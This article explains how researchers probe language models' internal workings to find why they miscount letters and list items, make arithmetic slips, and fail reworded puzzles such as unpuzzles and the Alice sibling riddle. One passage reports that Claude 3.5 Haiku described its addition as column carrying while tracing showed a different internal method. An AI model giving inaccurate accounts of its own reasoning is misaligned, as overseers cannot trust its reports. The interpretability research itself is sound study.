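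In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, probes recovered the letter count of a single token with more than 90% accuracy in the early layers, and the count for the whole word with more than 80% accuracy at the word's last token. The network therefore contained most of the table in Boman's argument and had combined the entries for different tokens. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the probes' accuracy fell below 80%. Some information had been lost, but far too little to explain answers close to chance. The probes could also recover the count in cases where the model went on to answer wrongly.

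### Where the right answer loses

Datta and colleagues next used a method called the logit lens. A network normally converts the list of numbers from its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the lists from earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of which answer is most probable at each layer.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes the list for each token separately. In the small Qwen model, the final layer's attention part shifted about 9 percentage points of probability away from the correct count, and its MLP shifted another 8. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, almost the whole effect came from the final MLP, at about 7.5 points. The researchers call this suppression, meaning that the last layers favour the model's default answer over the count that earlier layers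 contain.

These figures are averages over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, and they varied widely between prompts. In any wrong answer the correct count has to fall behind somewhere, so a drop was bound to appear. The logit lens is informative because it shows how late much of that drop came.

A probe or a logit lens only reads the network. To test what causes an answer, researchers have to change something inside it, and activation patching is a common way to do this. Take the prompts "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of a's in ada is", with the answers 1 and 2. The researchers run the network on both and save its internal states from the "apple" run. They then repeat the "ada" run but replace one state with the saved one. If the model now leans towards 1, that state carries information that affects the answer. They express the result as a share:

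restoration = (patched − ada) / (apple − ada)

Each term measures how strongly the model favours the answer "1" over the other answers in that run. A value of 1 means the single replacement fully restored the preference for "1", a value of 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it pushed the model further from that answer.

No single attention component carried the count. Replacing one usually restored less than 5%, and the effects were scattered over many layers. One component in the last layer of the small Qwen model consistently made the result worse, by 10 to 15%, which fits the idea of suppression. Apart from that, patching gave only weak support for suppression, and Datta and colleagues consider the method less precise for this purpose than the logit lens. Larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, showed the same patterns.

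### Lists of words

Models also miscount the items in a list, a task that doesn't involve spelling. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* tested whether tokens play a part in these errors by giving seven downloadable models the same 1,300 prompts. The prompts used five kinds of item, including common English words, rare words, foreign words and random strings of consonants and digits. For each kind, there were 20 lists of every length from 3 to 15 items.

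The random strings took up about four times as many tokens as the common words, yet all seven models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. For example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen was right on 70% of the lists of common words and 92% of the lists of random strings. Having more tokens per item does not make a list harder to count. The form of the input could still matter in another way, because random strings differ more from one another than common words do, which may help a model distinguish the items.

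The researchers trained probes on 520 lists of common words. When a model gave a wrong answer, the probe still recovered the true number of items in 85 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled answers were right about 7% of the time. Probes trained to read the wrong number the model was about to give were right in only 40 to 76% of cases. So at the last layer, just before the answer, the true count was easier to read than the model's own answer.

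However, the probes did not find a general counter. A probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15 items and was never right. When the training lists included longer ones and left out only one length, such as 12, a probe usually got that length right. The networks seem to represent list sizes in a form that a simple probe can decode only within the range it was trained on.

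The researchers had traced Qwen's errors to an MLP in a late layer, so they tried to correct them by reversing the direction of the MLP's output and halving its strength. This corrected 20% of the errors on lists of odd length in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 25% in the 14-billion one. In Google's Gemma 27B, which also does worse on odd lengths, it corrected only 5.5%. Two models can therefore make the same mistake for different internal reasons. Even in Qwen, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182, because it improved results on odd lengths and worsened them on even ones.

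Training a model to follow instructions appears to strengthen these habits. The base version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen was 47 percentage points more accurate on lists of common words with even lengths than on those with odd lengths. In the version trained to follow instructions, the gap was 77 points. The researchers searched the training data of another model, OLMo, but did not find out why it gives certain numbers more often.

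### Ten apples

Some models miscount even in a simpler task, where splitting words into tokens can't explain the errors. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five models the word "apple" ten times in a row, separated by spaces, and asked how often it appeared. Each "apple" was exactly one token. The versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters answered correctly. The smallest Qwen2.5 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 both answered 8, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered 14.

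The format made a large difference. With commas between the words, the larger Llama and the smallest Qwen gave the right answer, but the smaller Llama still answered 8. It also answered 8 when given ten repetitions of "cat" or "the", although it counted ten 1s and ten 0s correctly.

Venkatesh traced the smaller Llama's answer of 8 to one MLP block, about seven eighths of the way through the network. The logit lens showed 12 as the leading number before this block and 8 after it. Probes could read the true count almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. Venkatesh concludes that the block overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

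Some of the study's own results suggest that conclusion is too strong. Before the block, the leading number was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words that Venkatesh tested, so it was already wrong in most cases. With the block switched off, the model still answered 8 for ten apples, and it answered 16 for twelve. The block helps produce the error, but it does not simply suppress a correct count.

Another problem with the probes is that each extra apple in these prompts makes the text one token longer. A probe that could read the prompt's length would therefore appear to read the number of apples, even if the network had never counted anything.

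### Does the network use the count that a probe reads?

A probe shows that information is present, but the network's later layers may not use it. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) gives a geometric account of how this could happen. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, had to count things mentioned in a short passage, such as cats.

To choose a digit, a network compares its final list of numbers with a stored list for each digit. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the comparison depends on how closely two arrows point the same way. Garcia found that the arrow along which the count varied was almost at right angles to the arrows for the digits, with a cosine of at most 0.032 in either direction (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). The count could therefore change with hardly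 any effect on the digit the model chose. Random arrows in such a space are also nearly at right angles, so the finding suggests a missing connection more than active suppression.

Garcia tested this by retraining small parts of the model. Retraining only the stored lists for the nine digits raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among those digits. Accuracy was almost the same when the model could pick any token as the next one, but the model was never right when it wrote a reply freely. Retraining a small set of weights in the attention parts raised accuracy in free writing from 7.2% to 83.1%. Much of the trouble therefore lay in moving the count to the place where the model forms its answer. Garcia's probes had an advantage because they read the average state at the positions of the counted words, which Garcia had already located.

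Dai and Fan measured the counting capacities of 205 models and examined the internal states of six downloadable ones with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In early layers, a simple readout at the last token of the prompt gave the correct number of identical items between 69% and 96% of the time. By the last layer, its accuracy had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points. When a sequence exceeded the model's capacity, the early readout still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the last-layer readout fell as the count increased.

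The researchers then altered the number that the readout had found. Changing it at the last token almost never changed the model's answer, although the readout worked well there, so a count can be easy to read in a place where the network doesn't use it. Changing it at the position of every item, about halfway through the network, did shift the answer in three of the six models, but not in the other three.

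A larger replacement gave clearer evidence that models use a running count. Dai and Fan took the internal states of the last eight to twelve items in one sequence, put them into a sequence of a different length, and let the model continue with further items. If these states hold the running count, the model should continue from the number in the first sequence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases, Google's Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. These models do seem to keep and use a running count, though not very precisely.

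Dai and Fan also checked whether the networks represented only prompt length. In sequences that mixed the counted item with others, they could read the count and the total length separately, along nearly perpendicular directions, so the networks represent more than length. But the readout gave the exact count more often than the model's own answer did in only three of the six models. For the other three, these sequences provide no evidence that the network contains a better count than the one in its answer.

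### How much do tokens explain?

The cause of these errors depends on the task. Tokenization causes much of the difficulty models have in editing letters or finding their positions in familiar words. Wang and colleagues' byte model almost never failed at such edits, and Uzan and Pinter found that models made more errors locating letters in longer tokens.

Tokenization explains a smaller part of the errors in counting letters, though nobody has measured exactly how much. Splitting words into letters removed about a fifth of the errors in Zheng and colleagues' test. That may understate the effect, because the model had been trained on tokens. No one has yet published a counting test on a matched pair like Wang and colleagues'. But Datta and colleagues used probes to recover most letter counts from models whose answers were close to chance, so missing knowledge of spelling cannot be the main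 reason for those models' errors.

The number and length of tokens explain very little about why models miscount items in a list. Models miscount single-token words and do better on random strings that take up several tokens each. The more likely causes are that the running count is imprecise, that it is only weakly connected to the answer, and that training has biased the model toward particular numbers. The repair that worked on Qwen failed on Gemma, which shows that the contribution of each cause varies between models.

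Nearly all the evidence from inside networks comes from models that answer immediately. Datta and colleagues' largest model had 9 billion parameters, and Dai and Fan's had only 120 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the networks behind their leading chatbots, so outside researchers cannot check whether those networks lose a correct count in the same way.

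## How do models do arithmetic, and where does it go wrong?

Children learn to add 36 and 59 in columns. Six plus nine is 15, so they write 5 and carry the 1, then add it to the 3 and the 5 to get 9, which makes the answer 95. Researchers have traced sums like this one through several language models that answered in a single forward pass, and found methods quite unlike column addition.

### Adding 36 and 59

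In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024, computes this sum. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million "features", which often have a recognisable meaning. They mapped which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, then tested the map by suppressing features in the original model.

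The map for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. In the approximate path, features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. Its feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to a sum ending in 5. Together the two results point to 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

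In this account, the model doesn't carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. The approximate path supplies the tens digit, so its estimate has to be close enough. If the estimate were 88 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. That would look like a forgotten carry, but the cause would be a poor estimate.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens. When they traced the 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method. In their view, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of doing them developed as training adjusted the network to give better answers. A chatbot's description of its working is therefore poor evidence of how it made a mistake.

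The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

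These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Rules of thumb and dials

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a second account, based on two sizes of Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to do most of the arithmetic. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the question. For example, one neuron is active on 226 − 68 because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number.

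No single neuron picks out the correct answer, 158. The scores add up:

score of an answer = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here a is how active a neuron is, and v is how strongly it promotes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb that each affect the answer slightly.

To test whether the rules mattered, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the questions that rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model still got many of these questions right, partly because other rules also supported the right answer.

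The researchers then compared 50 questions that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons matched the questions it got wrong, but their combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. This weaker push is only a tentative explanation of the errors, because the sample was small and so was the difference.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more orderly picture. They found that GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 represent a number a largely through these quantities:

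a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of cosine and sine values gives the position of a hand on a dial, and the hand completes one turn every T numbers. On the dial for T = 10, 36 and 96 have the same position because both end in 6. Adding two numbers means adding their turns. 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths, so together they make one and a half turns, which leaves the hand at 5. On the dial for T = 100, they make 95 hundredths of a turn, which leaves the hand at 95.

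Adding lengths along a number line would be simpler, but it requires a very precise line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the best line they could to GPT-J's internal representation of numbers and used it to add. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

They also tested whether the model uses the dials. When they replaced GPT-J's internal state for a number with the values from their formula, the model kept most of its preference for the right answer. Removing the dials did about as much damage as removing the whole state. They could not find out how the network turns one dial by the amount on another. Their account also fitted Llama less well than the other two models.

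In all three accounts, the network works out several partial facts about the answer, such as its last digit and approximate size, and combines them. None includes a column-by-column procedure with carries. The accounts differ on how unified the method is. Nikankin and colleagues regard an earlier account based on periodic patterns as only part of a larger mixture. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the dials are central but accept that models may use other methods alongside them. Both studies used only numbers that fit in a single token, so neither explains how a model writes a longer answer piece by piece.

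### Ten too low

GPT-J made errors on 19.5% of sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether lost carries caused the errors. If so, the answers that were 10 too low should have come mainly from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, but these sums were not significantly more common among those errors than among the others. The researchers instead attribute the errors to the step that turns the dials into an answer. Numbers 10 above and 10 below the right one have the same position on the dial for 10, so they also get high scores. A slight general bias toward smaller numbers would explain why answers were more often too low than too high.

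### Working out 127 × 82

GPT-5.2's best-documented arithmetic error has the same look. In Sato's test, the model's first wrong product was 127 × 82, which it gave as 10,314. On paper, the calculation has three steps:

127 × 2 = 254

127 × 80 = 10,160

254 + 10,160 = 10,414

In the last step, the tens column is 5 + 6 = 11, which gives a tens digit of 1 and a carried 1. The hundreds column is then 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Without the carried 1, the hundreds digit is 3 and the total is 10,314, which is GPT-5.2's answer. Sato suspects a similar slip in a smaller model too, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose answer to 34 × 29 was 20 too high but had the right last digit.

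A lost carry would explain GPT-5.2's answer, but so would other errors. The model could have misremembered 254 as 154, or it could have used a method like those above and found the right last digits but misjudged the size of the result.

Models write numbers from left to right, which makes the comparison with pencil and paper even less certain. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left. If GPT-5.2's does the same, the correct answer is the tokens "104" and "14", and the model wrote "103" first. It had to choose the hundreds digit before writing the tens digit, although on paper the carry into the hundreds comes from the tens.

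Smaller models make cruder mistakes. The smallest Qwen2.5 model Sato tested gave 1 × 1 as 2, and the next size up gave 1 × 21 as 42. He also measured the correlation between a model's accuracy and how often the material appeared in a large collection of web text. It was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest, and Sato concludes that larger models rely less on memorised products and more on rules. The drop somewhat exaggerates this difference, because the largest model made very few errors, and any correlation is then likely to be small.

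### Why multiplication is harder to learn

Each column in an addition of two numbers contains two digits and a carry of at most 1. A column in a multiplication can contain several products and a much larger carry. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, then:

total in column k = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of this total goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 127 × 82, the columns work out as follows:

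| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×2 = 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 2×2 + 7×8 = 60 | 1 | 61 | 1 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 1×2 + 2×8 = 18 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Thousands | 1×8 = 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This method gives GPT-5.2's answer only if you carry 5 into the hundreds column instead of 6. So the same wrong number can look like a forgotten carry in one layout and a miscalculated carry in another.

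When two numbers are multiplied, each digit of the answer depends on its own column and every column to its right. For two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of single digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers to study why multiplication is so hard for them to learn. They wrote all digits from right to left so that each carry came before the digit it affected.

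A two-layer network trained only on questions and answers got about 1% of the products right. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but a product is correct only if all eight digits are. The network soon learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third, but it never learned the four in between. A 12-layer network did no better.

Another two-layer network first learned from examples that included the intermediate steps. The researchers removed a few steps in each round of training until only the question and answer remained. The network then got every test product right without writing any steps. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the results needed for each digit of the answer.

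Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers, but a network has difficulty learning how. Training improves a network through many small adjustments, and in ordinary training these eventually stopped improving the middle digits. Ordinary training lacked a signal about the intermediate totals, so in a third experiment Bai and colleagues gave a two-layer network the extra task of predicting each column's total. It reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps.

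*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this explanation, arguing that multiplication only seems to require links between distant digits because researchers write the problem on one line. If the products of the digits are laid out in a grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is a good argument about multiplication itself, but chatbots receive a question as a line of text, so they still face the harder version.

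### Which number skills lag behind

Yang and colleagues tested a much wider range of number skills, using 17 tasks from primary and secondary school, including arithmetic, comparing numbers, picking out digits and rounding. Their benchmark covers 41 combinations of these tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, and has 1,000 questions for each combination at each number length. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, had to answer without written reasoning or tools.

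GPT-4o was good at adding short numbers, but its accuracy fell quickly as they got longer:

| Digits in the longer number | Adding whole numbers | Adding decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 5–8 | 80% | 60% |
| 9–14 | about 40% | 15% |
| 15–20 | 15% | under 5% |

Less common notations were harder at any length. With fractions and scientific notation, even the better models averaged below 20% on numbers of one to four digits. A typical fraction question would be 8/7 + 3/5, whose answer is 61/35.

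Yang and colleagues were surprised by how badly the models handled individual digits. When they asked GPT-4o for the digit at a given position in one of the longest numbers, it was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models were also better at choosing the larger of two whole numbers when both had the same length and began with the same digits than when their lengths differed. A person can see at a glance that the longer whole number is larger. The researchers suggest that models compare numbers digit by digit and make little use of length.

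Part of the weakness comes from too little training on these tasks. After further training on them, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 matched or beat GPT-4o on several, including adding decimals. The training helped much less with picking out digits.

Tokenization also affects arithmetic more than it affects counting the items in a list. Yang and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with tokens of one, two or three digits. One-digit tokens generally worked best for addition and multiplication, and three-digit tokens did poorly. Even so, most of the leading models of 2024 used three-digit tokens.

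### Comparing 9.11 and 9.9

As a decimal, 9.9 equals 9.90, which is 0.79 larger than 9.11. In many other kinds of text, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Version 3.11 of the Python programming language is newer than version 3.9, verse 11 of a Bible chapter comes after verse 9, and 11 September comes after 9 September. A model's training text therefore contains both orders many times. Tokenizers that group digits add to the confusion, because they turn the "11" after the point into the same single token that stands for eleven elsewhere.

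In October 2024, the research laboratory Transluce looked for these other readings inside the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. Transluce's software grouped the neurons that influenced the answer by what they usually respond to. Some groups responded to Bible verses and others to dates such as September 11. When the researchers switched off the neurons for Bible verses, the model answered correctly. This is good evidence that those neurons contributed to Llama's error, but it doesn't show that the same reading caused the error in GPT-4o or Claude.

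In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) tested the same model on the same pair of numbers and found that the answer depended on how the question was laid out. With the labels "Q:" and "A:", Llama chose 9.11 every time. When the question ended in "Answer:" instead, it chose 9.8 every time. Sandoval ran each version 1,000 times, but with random sampling turned off, so the repetitions add little to a single run.

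He then repaired the error by copying the model's internal activity from the successful layout into the failing one. Copying whole layers produced gibberish, but copying only the attention part of layer 10, out of 32 layers, corrected the answer. Copying it in the opposite direction caused the error. The cause therefore acts well before layer 25, where the logit lens first showed a clear difference between the predicted answers for the two layouts.

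Attention in each layer of this model consists of 32 parallel units called heads. Sandoval reports that any eight even-numbered heads in layer 10 were enough for the repair, while no set of odd-numbered heads worked. He suggests that models may organise their work this way in general. That would be surprising, because a head's number is only a label. One error in one model is also weak evidence for a general pattern.

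The repair also did not work reliably on other numbers. Sandoval tried five pairs, and only two produced the error in the question-and-answer layout. The repair corrected the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11 but not that of 10.9 with 10.11. Llama correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 in both layouts, although a model that read every decimal as a version number would have chosen 8.12. The error depends on the particular numbers, and one possible reason is that 9/11 is a familiar date.

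The original failures of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, date from July 2024, but similar mistakes appeared when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout is not going smoothly* reported that users had caught it failing at simple algebra that earlier models got right. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 fails a very simple math question*, a user asked for x in 5.10 + x = 5.9, and the model answered −0.2 instead of 0.8, exactly 1 too low. Reading 5.10 and 5.9 as version numbers does not fully explain this error, since 9 − 10 would suggest an answer with a 1 in it.

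Rewording the prompt also helped in another thread, *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, where users discussed 5.9 = x + 5.11, which the chat version of GPT-5 got wrong. When one user added an instruction to write all numbers with the same number of decimal places, the model rewrote 5.9 as 5.90 and correctly found 0.79. Earlier text can also make a model less accurate. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes an experiment in which GPT-5 did worse on a simple algebra problem after being shown GPT-4o's faulty reasoning.

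These reports are individual cases from 2025, and Sato's tests of GPT-5.2 did not cover decimals, so neither gives an error rate for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The reports do suggest that the weakness was already narrow in GPT-5, since a user in the second thread said that even the smallest GPT-5 model, at its lowest reasoning setting, solved the equation nearly every time.

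## Why does a small change in the question change the answer?

Llama 3.1 compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly with some layouts of the question but not with others. Some models also solve a famous puzzle but fail an edited version whose answer is obvious, and some solve a riddle about a family with one set of numbers but not with another. A common explanation is that a model's answer is biased towards whatever appears often in its training text, even when only one answer can be right.

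### Common tasks and likely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues first stated this explanation in full in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), later published in a journal as *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it, which is the first and longest part of a language model's training. The researchers argue that traces of this training remain when people use the model for something else. They compare this to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs.

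Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that follow a fixed rule, such as decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a set number of places later in the alphabet. To decode it, you move every letter back by that number. The method is the same for every shift, but most examples on the internet use a shift of 1, 3 or 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. In one failure, it decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

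Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special use. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions far less often. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%, so reversing an order is not in itself hard for the model.

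The likelihood of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was jumbled words. It also counted 30 letters in a list of 29, and 30 appears much more often in text. Poor spelling can't explain the cipher results, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words in a separate test.

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show why likelihood could affect a task with only one right answer:

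P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that text is in general. Only one answer fits a cipher exactly, so for a perfect decoder the first term would be zero for all the others, and the second would make no difference. A real network is never that certain, so if it rates the right sentence as fitting five times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 20 times as common, the wrong one comes out four times as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it calculated the two terms separately, not that it actually does.

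GPT-4 did worse on a shift of 13 than on shifts of 1 and 3, which fits this explanation less well because 13 was the most common shift in the web text the researchers checked. They had to estimate these frequencies from public collections of text, which may differ from the text OpenAI trained on.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Written reasoning had reduced the dependence on common text but not removed it. The model was much better at rare tasks. For example, it was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It sorted easy word lists equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did worse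 in reverse when every word began with "i".

### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

Malek and colleagues lengthened counting and logic tasks to find where models fail. They also tested the effect of making questions easier by turning 97 well-known puzzles from the internet into "unpuzzles", changing as little of the text as possible to make each answer obvious.

One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no, and the proof takes some insight. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons ended up one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so their difference must have been a multiple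 of 3 at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so this can't happen.

The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a different yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the proof for the original puzzle and never mentioned this pairing. It found that the proof did not rule out an all-maroon island, then concluded that the island could become all maroon. That doesn't follow, because something else could make it impossible.

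All ten models in the main test did worse on the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the puzzles and 74.2% of the unpuzzles, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% and 62.9%. The gap was larger for some older models, such as GPT-4o, which scored 75.3% and 19.6%.

Human readers also checked the written solutions for steps or assumptions that belonged to the original puzzle. They found some in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and in 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 gave almost the whole solution to the original puzzle and so got the unpuzzle wrong.

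A model could fail an unpuzzle because it remembers the original or because it can't handle even the simpler logic. To separate these explanations, Malek and colleagues reworded 64 unpuzzles so that they no longer resembled the originals. The chameleons became football fans: 31 support Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third. The logic is the same as in the unpuzzle, and the answer is just as easy to find. These are the percentages of correct answers on that set of 64:

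| Model | Puzzle | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models improved with the new wording, by 5 to 19 percentage points. Rewording should not have helped if the models simply couldn't follow the easy logic. The improvement therefore suggests that their errors came from memory of the original, which the familiar wording triggers whether or not it applies.

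But memory is only part of the explanation, since o1 still missed 41% of the reworded questions, which no longer looked like famous puzzles. The rewording may also have helped in other ways. o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new versions, which the researchers then checked, and a model may process its own phrasing more easily.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

Changing only the numbers can also change whether a model is right. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, studied a riddle they first published in 2024. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is, "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. If she has three brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters.

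The researchers wrote four versions of the question with different numbers, none above seven, and asked each model every version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Telling it to think carefully did not remove the difference. GPT-4o averaged 59% correct across the four versions, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models scored well below 40%, and many never answered correctly, often giving persuasive explanations for their wrong answers.

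Three control questions about the same family helped narrow down the cause. They were how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the riddle did well on all three, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The third control is especially informative because its answer is also M + 1, so the model has to count Alice as a girl and add one, just as in the riddle. The researchers also matched the controls' correct answers to the riddle's, so a preference for certain numbers can't explain the swings by itself. The models were unreliable at recognizing that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

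The study does not show why one set of numbers worked better than another. Chatbots may be relying on familiar examples, but the researchers did not search any training text for them. The study also used only four versions, which the researchers list as a limitation.

Researchers found signs that a model can learn the riddle without learning the general method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the riddle became public, and solved nearly every version. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy fell sharply on a slightly different riddle that mentioned both Alice and Bob. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on examples of the original riddle, and it showed the same pattern. This shows that exposure to the riddle could explain Claude's results, but not that Anthropic's training data contained it.

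Reasoning models did better but were still inconsistent. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek R1 averaged 59%, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder math problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's written reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 but 0.3% on the friends question. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less and averaged above 70% on the friends question and two harder versions.

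*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, applied a similar idea to GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. According to Malek and colleagues, common models scored lower when the researchers changed the numbers or added irrelevant information. Nezhurina and colleagues object that the study found no real breakdown in strong models, and that GPT-4o and even a small Llama 3 handled the altered problems well. Irrelevant information can make a problem harder for anyone, so a lower score on such questions doesn't show that a model had memorised the originals.

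### Fifty metres to the car wash

The best-known recent example, which does not depend on a famous puzzle, is from February 2026. A Mastodon user told four chatbots that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

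In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich first put the question to each model once through Opper, a company that provides access to models from many developers. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason, and 42 of the 53 chose "walk". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, 33 never chose "drive" and only five always did: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older, smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 chose "drive" seven times out of ten.

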